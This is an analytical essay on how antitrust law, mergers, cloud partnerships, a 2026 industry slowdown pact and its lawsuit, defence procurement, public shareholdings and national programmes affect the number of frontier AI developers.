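Authorities cannot use antitrust law to create a new developer just because there are few. A company may lawfully be the only one left if it won with a better product. American courts rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than about half of its market, so a case against a leading developer would depend heavily on how the court defined the market. OpenAI had about a third of language-model revenue in early 2026 by one estimate, but a much larger share of consumer chatbots. That is presumably why the plaintiffs in *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*,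 a consumer class action over Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, argue that consumer generative AI is a market of its own.

### The break-up of AT&T

Until 1984 AT&T provided most local telephone service in the United States, carried nearly all long-distance calls and made its own equipment. Rivals such as MCI could build long-distance lines, but most of their calls had to start and end on AT&T's local wires. The Justice Department sued in November 1974, arguing that AT&T used its local monopoly to obstruct competitors in the other two businesses. Under a 1982 settlement, AT&T gave up its 22 local companies on 1 January 1984 and kept long distance, manufacturing and most of its research laboratory. The local companies were regrouped into seven regional ones, which had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms and could not offer long-distance service across regions.

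Each of the seven regional companies served its own territory, so they did not compete with one another for households. New competition came in long distance, where AT&T's share of revenue fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to roughly half by the mid-1990s. The break-up worked because it separated the wires that rivals depended on from the business in which they could compete. But Congress relaxed the break-up's restrictions in 1996, and by the end of 2006 mergers had reduced the seven regional companies to three, one of which had bought its former parent and taken the name AT&T.

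The case took nine years from lawsuit to break-up. Nine years before December 2026, OpenAI had not yet released its first GPT model.

To add a frontier developer this way, a court would have to split an existing one. This would be easier in one respect than splitting a telephone company, because both successors could keep a copy of the same trained model. But they would have to divide the researchers and chips, and each would need to pay for its own next training run. Suppose that in the free-entry model, with S = 100, each firm has fixed costs of 4.2 a year, so the market has room for three firms. If a court splits one of them, each of the four resulting firms earns 4 before fixed costs and loses 0.2 after them. Eventually one of them will leave or look for a buyer.

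### Hiring the people instead of buying the company

In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three co-founders and most of its roughly 70 employees, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. In June Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and several colleagues and licensed Adept's technology. In August Google rehired Character.AI's founders, who had left Google to start it, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. All three start-ups continued to exist after losing the people who had built their models.

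The form of these deals matters because American companies must notify the authorities before a large purchase of shares or assets, and then usually wait 30 days. Hiring someone is not a purchase of assets, and the agencies have long treated a licence the same way if it leaves the seller free to license the same technology to others. A company can therefore hire a rival's team and license its models without notifying the authorities in advance. The authorities can still sue afterwards, when the team has already moved.

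Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) went further than other regulators. It decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team counted as a merger, because the staff and their know-how amounted to a business, but cleared it in September 2024 because Inflection was too small a competitor in Britain. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger but had no jurisdiction over one so small. In the United States, the FTC reportedly looked into the Inflection and Adept deals and the Justice Department into Character.AI, but neither has brought a case.

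Ordinary merger arithmetic would hardly have helped. If a company with 20 percent of the market buys one with 0.5 percent, the concentration index rises by

2 × 20 × 0.5 = 20 points

which is far below the 100 points at which the agencies presume harm. The smaller company would need more than 2.5 percent. An authority would have to argue instead that the start-up might have become an important rival later, which is hard to prove about a company with few customers.

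Inflection had the best claim to be such a rival. Twelve days before the deal, it had released a model that came close to GPT-4 in the company's own tests. But it had raised about $1.5 billion, which would cover two weeks of Anthropic's current spending on computing power and infrastructure. Adept had raised much less and had never been near the frontier. Character.AI largely stopped training large models after its deal and used other developers' open models instead, because its new management thought the cost had become absurd. Blocking all three deals would probably have left one more developer near the frontier for a year or so, and it is doubtful that this developer would have lasted until 2026. A court also could not have made Inflection's researchers stay, because California, where many of these people work, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

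Strict merger control can also discourage newcomers. Suppose investors consider putting $1 billion into a start-up that has a 10 percent chance of becoming a leader worth $8 billion. If regulators would block a sale after failure and the investors would recover nothing, the investment is worth $0.8 billion on average and they stay out. If a large company could buy the failed start-up's team for $0.5 billion, the average rises to $1.25 billion and they invest.

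Skrmetti (Tennessee's attorney general) and Frazier worry more about the opposite mistake, that passive regulators are letting large companies absorb AI start-ups as they once let social media companies buy their young rivals. Such deals are hard to undo later. The FTC let Facebook (now Meta) buy Instagram in 2012, sued to undo the purchase in 2020 and lost in November 2025, when a judge found that it had not proved Meta was a monopolist at that point. This argument supports reviewing hiring deals before they happen, but blocking them only where the start-up had a realistic way to pay for its next model.

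### Partnerships with cloud companies

The surviving independent developers took a different kind of deal. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic, in return for shares and a large customer for their computing power. In January 2025 the FTC's staff published a report on these partnerships, which by then involved more than $20 billion. The investors had rights to part of the developers' revenue or profits, some say in their decisions and various forms of exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud service. Staff warned that the deals could limit other companies' access to computing power and engineers, make it harder for the developers to change suppliers, and give the investors confidential information about them. The report made no finding that anyone had broken the law.

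An investment costs the investor less when the developer spends the money on the investor's own services. If a cloud company invests $4 billion, the developer spends it all on the investor's cloud, and supplying that service costs $3 billion, the investor has bought a $4 billion stake for $3 billion. An ordinary investment fund cannot do this. The partnerships therefore probably raised the number of frontier developers, since Anthropic in particular might not have found the same sums elsewhere in 2023. Mondaq's *Cracking Down on AI* notes more generally that such deals can open a market or exclude others from it, depending on their terms.

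British regulators examined the partnerships one by one and concluded that none qualified for merger review. In the case of Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, the Competition and Markets Authority found that the two companies remained distinct. AI Now Institute's *Aggressively Weaponizing Scaled Assets to Lock In Absolute Advantage* is scathing about that decision. The institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, thinks the agency gave up before reaching the real question.

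The number of firms does hide something here. Legal filings in 2025 put Google's stake in Anthropic at 14 percent, without voting rights. A company with such a stake has less reason to take customers from its partner, because it gets back 14 cents of every dollar of profit the partner keeps. The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop worked out in 2000 how to add this to the concentration index. If a firm with share a owns a fraction β of a rival with share b, and has no control over it, the index rises by β × a × b. For two of three equal firms that is

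0.14 × 33.3 × 33.3 ≈ 156 points

A full merger between them would add 2,222 points. The stake adds about 7 percent as much, which is small but more than the 100-point increase that would worry the agencies in a merger.

In the search case, the Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected, and the department dropped the demand in March 2025. A forced sale would have removed the 156 points but might also have made it harder for Anthropic to raise money.

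### A merger that removed no developer

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026 in a share exchange that valued xAI at about $250 billion. Musk already controlled both companies. SpaceX had no share of the market for AI models, so the merger left the concentration index unchanged, and no authority publicly challenged it. If anything, the merger made xAI more likely to survive, since xAI had been spending far more than it earned and could now draw on SpaceX's revenue.

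| Deal | What authorities did | Likely number of developers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, 2024 | Britain reviewed and cleared it; the FTC reportedly inquired | One more near the frontier, perhaps briefly |
| Amazon and Adept, 2024 | The FTC reportedly inquired | Same |
| Google and Character.AI, 2024 | The Justice Department reportedly inquired | Same at the frontier |
| Cloud companies' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic | FTC staff report; Britain found no merger | Probably fewer |
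| SpaceX and xAI, 2026 | No public challenge | Same, or one fewer |

### Separating clouds from models

Narechania and Sitaraman, who see signs of natural monopoly in AI, think that suing companies after the harm is done will achieve less than rules that shape the market in advance. They draw on the law of railways, telephones and other utilities. Their strongest remedy would separate cloud computing from AI models and applications, so that a cloud company would sell computing power to everybody, like electricity, and have no model of its own to favour. The Hepburn Act of 1906 did something similar when it barred railways from carrying most goods made by companies in which they had a stake, so that they had no reason to favour their own coal over a competitor's. Narechania and Sitaraman like the rule partly because it is easy to enforce, since an official need only check whether a company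 is in the forbidden business.

A milder alternative is a non-discrimination rule, under which Google could keep both its cloud and its Gemini models but would have to offer outside developers the same access and published prices as its own researchers get. Chipmakers could face a similar duty while chips are scarce. Narechania and Sitaraman consider this second best, because regulators would have to examine how a company treats each customer, and customers who depend on the company may be afraid to complain. They also propose a common way of connecting software to different companies' models, so that customers could switch easily, much as phone rules let people keep their numbers when they change carriers.

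Finally, they suggest a public option, a government-run cloud that would compete with private ones and limit their prices. They want the government to own the cloud's machines, because if it only paid for researchers to use Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, it would strengthen the companies it meant to discipline.

In economic theory, a company that dominates chips or cloud computing can deny them to rival developers, and one that dominates operating systems can keep rivals away from customers. Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, calls this foreclosure. But under a strict separation rule like the Hepburn Act's, Amazon and Google could not have supplied Anthropic with computing power while owning part of it, so Anthropic would have had to find other investors or another cloud. Google would have had to give up either its cloud or DeepMind, which would then have lost its privileged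 access to Google's chips. Separation would probably help small developers that rent computing power more than it would increase the number of companies at the frontier.

Goldstein and Salib object most strongly to utility regulation, in which the government accepts one dominant firm and controls its prices and quality. They argue that nobody can set sensible quality standards in advance because experts disagree about how to improve AI. They also doubt that a public developer would reach the frontier, since it would have to match private-sector pay and might merely displace private investment. If AI did turn out to be a natural monopoly, they would advise doing "nothing, at least for now".

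This is a good argument against price controls, but it barely applies to separation or equal access, which Goldstein and Salib accept are meant to increase competition. They deliberately leave out companies that own several layers of the supply chain, and those companies are Narechania and Sitaraman's main concern. Their one relevant example is Google, which designs its own AI chips and has become a competitor to Nvidia because it also builds models and runs a cloud. A rule separating all the layers might have prevented that. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* takes a similar view of the whole market, noting that the most visible leader in consumer AI is OpenAI, not one of the older technology giants.

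### The September 2026 exchange

Merger law and separation are meant to keep competitors apart, but on 12 September 2026 Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development. He thought it would help if the government mediated, or at least made it possible for the laboratories to talk. The government would not have to take part, but it would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

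Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably that day. Altman said OpenAI would match a commitment Anthropic had made on outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Two days later he said OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting work. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

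On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI's name since the merger) in a federal court in California. In the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, they seek to represent all paying subscribers in the country and are asking for an injunction and three times their losses. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements and describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

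### The case under section 1

The plaintiffs must first show an agreement. Competitors who merely behave alike, or who independently reach the same decision, do not break section 1. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and it cites the weeks of joint work that Lehane confirmed. It also cites the talk of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. The companies can answer that they only endorsed an opinion. Nothing in the public exchange fixed a date, a limit on training or a penalty for deviating, and OpenAI could have copied a commitment on evaluators independently.

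If there was an agreement, the court must decide which legal standard applies. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. The plaintiffs say that rivals who agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition are limiting output, because customers get worse models for their money.

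Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that an industry may not decide otherwise. The companies have one useful precedent. In 1984 the Court found that American college sports leagues had illegally limited television broadcasts, but it used the rule of reason because teams cannot play each other without agreeing on some things. The companies could similarly argue that nobody can verify a safety pause alone.

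The plaintiffs object to a "shortcut" in which collective restraint replaces individual responsibility, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down by itself and that all of them may jointly ask Congress for regulation. The complaint traces the coordination to a July statement in which AI company employees described the intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. That description may help the defence as much as the plaintiffs, since it explains why one company is unlikely to slow down voluntarily.

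Damages would be difficult to calculate, because someone would have to estimate how good the models would otherwise have been. Suppose a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5 percent less. Each subscriber would lose $12 a year and could recover three times that, or $36. With 20 million subscribers, damages would total $720 million, about what Anthropic alone spends on computing power and infrastructure in a week. An injunction against further coordination would probably matter more to the companies.

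Levine (2026) reported on 3 October, in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, that the court had not certified a class in the case and that subscribers had nothing to claim yet.

### Who should be able to permit a slowdown?

The companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline suggests, the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Trump had already dismissed the calls for regulation, yet he signed the White House accord, under which the companies are to write safety standards together. Meetings to write those standards may be lawful, but the president's signature does not exempt them from the Sherman Act.

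A waiver from an agency would also protect the companies less than Amodei's phrase suggests. The Justice Department can promise not to sue, but that does not bind private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* or state attorneys general. Immunity from their suits has to come from a statute. The Defense Production Act already lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. The government used it in the Covid-19 pandemic so that companies could coordinate medical supplies. An administration that regards the AI companies' request as an attempt to keep out competitors is unlikely to use it for them.

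Nicholas Felstead, a legal researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, has made the fullest case for changing the rules. Before the September exchange, Felstead argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that uncertainty alone can deter companies from useful joint work on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but, possibly for this reason, used only models they had already released.

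A pause is the hardest kind of cooperation to defend. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and the others stop work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself, the legal risk is low, but there is little reason to expect the others to follow. If they sign a contract to stop, a court might hold it illegal per se. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would fall somewhere in between. The features that make a pause work, such as commitments, notices, inspections and penalties, would also prove to a court that an agreement existed.

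A 1984 law protects joint research from per se condemnation and triple damages, but it excludes agreements that limit output. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead suggests that Congress could extend this protection to limits tied to a specific danger, for a fixed time and under public review. Congress could also copy the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Felstead also suggests that the agencies could act without Congress by replacing the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. They asked for public comment on this in February 2026. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds, because a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with anyone.

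Hanley and Rao are much more suspicious of the companies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), in *Washington Monthly*, calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". It still sets out how to organise safety talks between the companies until Washington provides real leadership.

The antitrust experts whom the Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, consulted in November were closer to Hanley and Rao than one might expect. Most of those quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption and wanted guidance from the agencies, perhaps in letters that assess a particular plan in advance. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that if safety could justify less competition, other social goals would soon be used to justify it too. A third called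 for regulation, saying the developers had shown that their own incentives would not make AI safe. The Chamber published the answers without names or a count, so they show the arguments better than the balance of opinion.

An American exemption would not apply abroad, and EU law also forbids agreements that restrict competition. Constantin notes that companies have nobody in Europe to ask for a waiver. Since 2004 they have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for an exception, with at most informal guidance from the Commission.

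### Would an exemption freeze the present leaders?

An agreement that only slowed its members would probably have the opposite effect. In the free-entry model with S = 100 and F = 3, four firms each earn 1 after fixed costs. If they agreed to slow down and each cut its fixed cost to 2, each would earn 2. A fifth firm with the same fixed cost would then earn 2.8 before that cost and 0.8 after it, so it would enter. Followers would also catch up faster, as they would under a waiting period that applied only to the leaders.

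The members would then have both a reason and the means to keep others out. They could stop selling their best models to developers that had not joined, which would make distillation harder. They could share safety methods only with one another while customers and regulators came to expect those methods from every developer. Google, which is both a developer and a cloud company, could refuse to rent chips to outsiders. Rivals that agreed to do these things today would risk a lawsuit for organising a boycott. An exemption could keep the group closed only if it covered such agreements, and not just discussions of tests and dangers.

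Exclusion can also serve safety, because a pause achieves little if a company outside it trains the dangerous model anyway. A company that joins out of concern for safety might therefore ask for the same power over outsiders as one that joins out of self-interest. Open membership, a fixed end date and an official at the meetings would help to tell the two apart. A legal duty on every developer above a threshold would do so more reliably, because the companies would not decide whom to exclude.

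Meta would be an early test of a pause. It is not a defendant in *Buist*, it has been close to the frontier within the past year, and it has enough money to use a pause to catch up. If it could join on the same terms as the others, the number of leaders might rise. If it stayed out and kept training, the members would have to resume their own work or stop Meta's, and stopping Meta's would require the broad exemption.

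## Could governments choose the developers as buyers, partners or owners?

An antitrust exemption would let the leading developers decide together whom to admit. A government can also choose developers itself, without a licensing law. It can buy from some companies and not others, take shares in them, give them chips or data, or start its own project. The United States has done much of this with weapons and nuclear power.

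### Fifty-one contractors, then five

In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited 20 to 25 heads of defence companies to dinner. Perry used a graph to show them that there were more companies than the shrinking post-Cold War budget could support. He predicted that some would go out of business and encouraged the others to merge, but did not say which would survive. One guest later called the evening the "Last Supper" (Mullins, 2025, *The Myths of the Last Supper*).

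The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) counts 51 aerospace and defence prime contractors (companies that sell directly to the department) before the mergers of the 1990s and five after: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. Its figures for particular weapons show smaller falls, most of which happened before 1998.

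| American suppliers of | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Mullins argues that the industry would have consolidated without the dinner. One study she cites found that defence mergers tracked mergers in the rest of the economy more closely than they tracked defence spending. Another concluded that consolidation would have happened even without the Pentagon's approval. The number of Pentagon suppliers in key sectors had already fallen from 118,489 to 38,007 between 1982 and 1987, though most of those suppliers were presumably small firms, not prime contractors.

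The timing of the mergers suggests that the Pentagon had some influence. In July 1993 it began letting companies charge some merger costs to their defence contracts. GAO's *Defense Industry Consolidation* (1994) counts four large mergers in the 16 months to December 1993 and five in the first seven months of 1994, so the pace nearly tripled. Brookings reported that Lockheed Martin alone expected at least $1 billion for its merger. But according to GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1997), the department had paid only $179.2 million in restructuring costs by September 1996 and attributed about 10 percent of that to the new policy. That is about $18 million, too little to have reshaped the industry. The Pentagon's encouragement probably mattered more, because it showed companies that their main customer would not object to mergers, and Mullins accepts that it helped some of them avoid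 antitrust challenges.

Lower spending would have removed many firms anyway. The Pentagon's budget for buying equipment fell by roughly two thirds in real terms between 1985 and 1997. In the free-entry model, such a cut shrinks a market with room for 13 firms to seven, and one with room for eight to four. The Pentagon ended up with three suppliers in both markets. The rest of the fall in the number of suppliers may come from the rising cost of developing each generation of weapons, or from mergers that the Pentagon could have opposed.

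In 1998 the Justice Department, with the Pentagon's support, sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman, and the companies abandoned the deal. The government had already let the number of major defense contractors fall to five, and the lawsuit kept it from falling further.

A government can also keep a new company in business by buying from it. In December 2008 SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was nearly out of money when NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station.

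### Nuclear power: from one owner to many

Nuclear power began as a government monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the United States government ownership of all fissile material and of the plants that produced it in quantity. A new agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, owned the laboratories and factories and hired companies to run them. A 1954 act let private companies build and own reactors under licence, but until 1964 they had to lease their fuel from the government.

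Permission was not enough to attract them, so from 1955 the commission offered money for research and waived the charge for fuel for up to seven years. In 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability for an accident to $560 million, of which the government would cover $500 million. The first full-scale plant opened that December at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, with a reactor owned by the commission and turbines owned by a local utility.

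Four companies went on to supply nearly all American power reactors: Westinghouse, General Electric, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering. The two largest had learned the business as government contractors. Westinghouse had built the reactor for the first nuclear submarine, and General Electric had run the plutonium works at Hanford. So when the government opened the industry, its former contractors were well ahead of other companies. The same could happen if a government ran a single AI project and later let private developers back in. A state can also license private developers while keeping control of a crucial input, as the US government did with uranium. It enriched the country's uranium until the 1990s, decades after it had given up its monopoly on reactors.

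### What the Pentagon buys from AI developers

In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Using four suppliers kept it from depending on a single company and did not change the number of developers.

The contracts are too small to determine which developers survive. Anthropic spends $200 million on computing power and infrastructure in about two days. Unlike a missile maker, which has hardly any customers besides governments, Anthropic earns nearly all its revenue from other customers.

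Qualifying as a supplier takes time, however. Anthropic was vetted for 18 months before it was cleared to work on top-secret projects, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A newcomer would have to wait while companies that already had clearance gained experience with classified work. The government also has data that developers cannot buy elsewhere. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to combine its scientific data and supercomputers into the Genesis Mission, a platform for AI research. The following month the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including the leading AI developers. If it had chosen a single partner, that developer might have gained an advantage in scientific work.

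### The dispute with Anthropic

The court's order describes how the relationship with Anthropic broke down. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use of its Claude models and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It believed that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" clause.

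On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

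Anthropic sued in two courts because two different laws allow the department to exclude suppliers. The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a chance to respond, and gone beyond the procurement law it had invoked. The judge noted that the department could still choose its own AI supplier.

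On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way on the second law, a 2018 act on supply chain security. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two of the three judges found "ample support" for the view that using Claude in the department's information systems posed a national security risk. They noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had blocked tasks that government users requested, and held that the department had acted because of a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions. The California court had also examined the refusals and found that the main example involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial model.

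On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

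The two measures could affect a developer very differently. The surviving measure keeps Claude out of military systems, including those that contractors run. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A loss of $3 billion a year would be under 5 percent of its revenue, and its models still led several rankings in the autumn.

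Hegseth's wider ban could have been fatal to Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, and cloud companies supply almost all of Anthropic's computing power. If the ban had held and the department had enforced it literally, Anthropic's suppliers would have had to choose between Anthropic and the military. The ban would then have had the same effect as revoking a licence, without a licensing law or a hearing. Of the two rulings, the California one therefore matters more for the number of developers.

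The "any lawful use" clause affects which developers sell to the government, whatever happens in court. A company that insists on its own limits loses military business, which rivals can take by accepting the clause. The loss is small for a developer with Anthropic's other customers, but a younger company that depended on government work could hardly afford to refuse.

### Public shares in the leading developers

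In 2026 Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed public stakes in AI companies. OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation, according to Tom's Hardware. Altman suggested that every leading American developer give the same proportion to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil wealth. The plan might need an act of Congress.

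Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies, with board seats and votes, according to Quartz. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, values that fund at $7 trillion and argues that AI companies are a poor fit for a model built on oil. The Cato Institute (2026) considers Sanders's version the more legally doubtful of the two. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and a court might treat a compulsory transfer of shares as a taking even if Congress called it a tax. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, nevertheless thinks supporters of nationalisation have the momentum.

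A 5 percent stake without votes would not change the number of developers. An owner with half the votes in all three leaders would control them. The concentration index would then rise from 3,333 to 10,000 if it were calculated by controlling owner instead of by company.

Either stake would also give the government a financial reason to discourage newcomers. In the free-entry model's usual example, a fourth firm's entry cuts the combined profit of the first three from 9.75 to 3. A government that owned half of those three would lose about 3.4 a year, and one that owned 5 percent would lose about 0.3. Customers would gain 3.9 from the extra competition. A government that gave their gains the same weight as its own revenue would therefore still let the fourth firm in, but the treasury would notice its loss before customers noticed their gain.

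Investors might also hold back. In the previous section's example, a $1 billion investment in a start-up with a 10 percent chance of success was worth $1.25 billion on average. If investors expect the state to take half of any company that succeeds, the average falls to $0.85 billion and they don't invest. If they expect it to take 5 percent, the average is $1.21 billion and they still invest.

Tech Policy Press argues that nationalisation has already begun, if the word includes equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts, and control over who gets chips. This definition is broad enough to cover governments that have no say in how a developer is run. But a government that is at once a developer's shareholder, customer and chip supplier may not need to own it outright to influence its decisions.

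### National developers

Other governments have mostly tried to add a developer of their own. France's public investment bank is a shareholder in Mistral, whose largest investor in 2025 was the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in that year's round, which would pay for less than three weeks of Anthropic's computing. In China, investors backed by the city of Hangzhou put more than 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) into Z.ai in March 2025, and other cities followed.

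In 2025, India chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national model and gave it access to 4,096 H100 chips for six months. That is far fewer chips than a frontier model needs.

South Korea's programme comes closest to choosing which developers survive. In August 2025 the government selected five teams to build a national model, lent them computing power and planned to eliminate some every six months until two remained. In January 2026 it dropped two, Naver, the country's largest internet company, and the AI business of the gaming company NC. Naver's model had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen, and the rules favoured models that Koreans had built themselves. The losers could continue developing AI with their own money, so the contest decides only who gets public support.

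Gulf states have funded their own AI developers and invested in American ones. The United Arab Emirates funds the Falcon models through a research institute in Abu Dhabi, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up the AI company Humain in 2025. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic. The Gulf states' own models are well behind the frontier, so their largest effect on the number of frontier developers has probably been through funding American ones.

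None of these national developers has reached the frontier. Z.ai has come closest, and it relied on private investors and commercial customers as well as on cities. Public support has so far kept more developers in the following group than the market alone would have, but money on this scale is not enough to put a developer among the leaders.

### How a single allied project could be built

Some proposals would merge the leading developers' largest training runs into one project. In November 2024 the commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives a more detailed plan for a partnership between the American government, allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and companies that could include Nvidia, TSMC, Google,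 OpenAI and Anthropic. The plan's closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and whose costs allies share.

| Phase | What the partners do | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agreement | Settle funding, sites and partners, and order the next generation of AI chips in advance | Treaties or contracts, and money from several parliaments |
| 2. Pilot | Build one cluster in the United States and train a frontier model | Land, power, permits, and military-grade security |
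| 3. Growth | Buy the next chips and train the next model, every one to two years | Repeated funding, if the pilot succeeds |
| 4. Consolidation | Sell the newest chips first, and eventually only, to the partnership | Control over chipmakers' sales |
| 5. Agreements with rivals | Let countries such as China verify what the project is training | Arms-control methods |

The number of developers changes in phase 4. Private companies could still legally train frontier models, but they would receive chips only after the partnership had finished with them. They could join the partnership, train smaller models, or adapt the partnership's models. Belfield writes that this could take the field "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". If the four projects had equal shares, the concentration index would rise from 2,500 to 10,000.

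Because a new generation of chips comes every one to two years, a private developer outside the project would be at least that far behind in hardware. The gap in ability would be smaller, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to match a given model. The developer could also distil the partnership's models if customers could query them. Belfield assumes that computing power will continue to drive progress and says the plan would be much less attractive if that changed.

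Phase 4 would need powers that the American government doesn't clearly have. The Defense Production Act lets it require companies to fill government orders first, which might be enough to give the partnership priority. Banning chip sales to anyone else would probably need a new law, and the companies left out would challenge it. The partnership could instead pay for exclusive contracts, but Nvidia would presumably want a high price to give up every other buyer of its best chips.

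Belfield thinks outright nationalisation is very unlikely. Buying the leading companies at market prices would cost trillions, as OpenAI alone was worth $852 billion in March 2026. Seizing them would provoke strong legal and political opposition. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. American officials also have little recent experience of running large companies.

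The partnership would be expensive even if the government bought none of the developers. Belfield expects a cluster for the largest training run possible by 2030 to need about five gigawatts. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the cluster would cost $190 billion, nearly a fifth of a year's American defence spending. Governments have borrowed on this scale in wars and financial crises, but Belfield suspects that they will treat AI more like climate change, as a long-term problem that private investors can help to fund.

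When Belfield wrote, it seemed companies might soon be unable to pay for frontier training alone, and sharing the cost was a main reason for the partnership. Private money has kept up with the cost so far. If Anthropic's yearly computing bill quadrupled again, it would approach the cost of Belfield's cluster. The financial case for pooling depends on whether revenue can keep up with such spending.

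Protecting the project from foreign spies might mean excluding staff with close family in hostile countries, restricting travel, and moving researchers into windowless rooms without their phones. Belfield expects this to hurt recruitment and slow research. A company that wanted to stay independent could offer better working conditions until it lost access to chips in phase 4.

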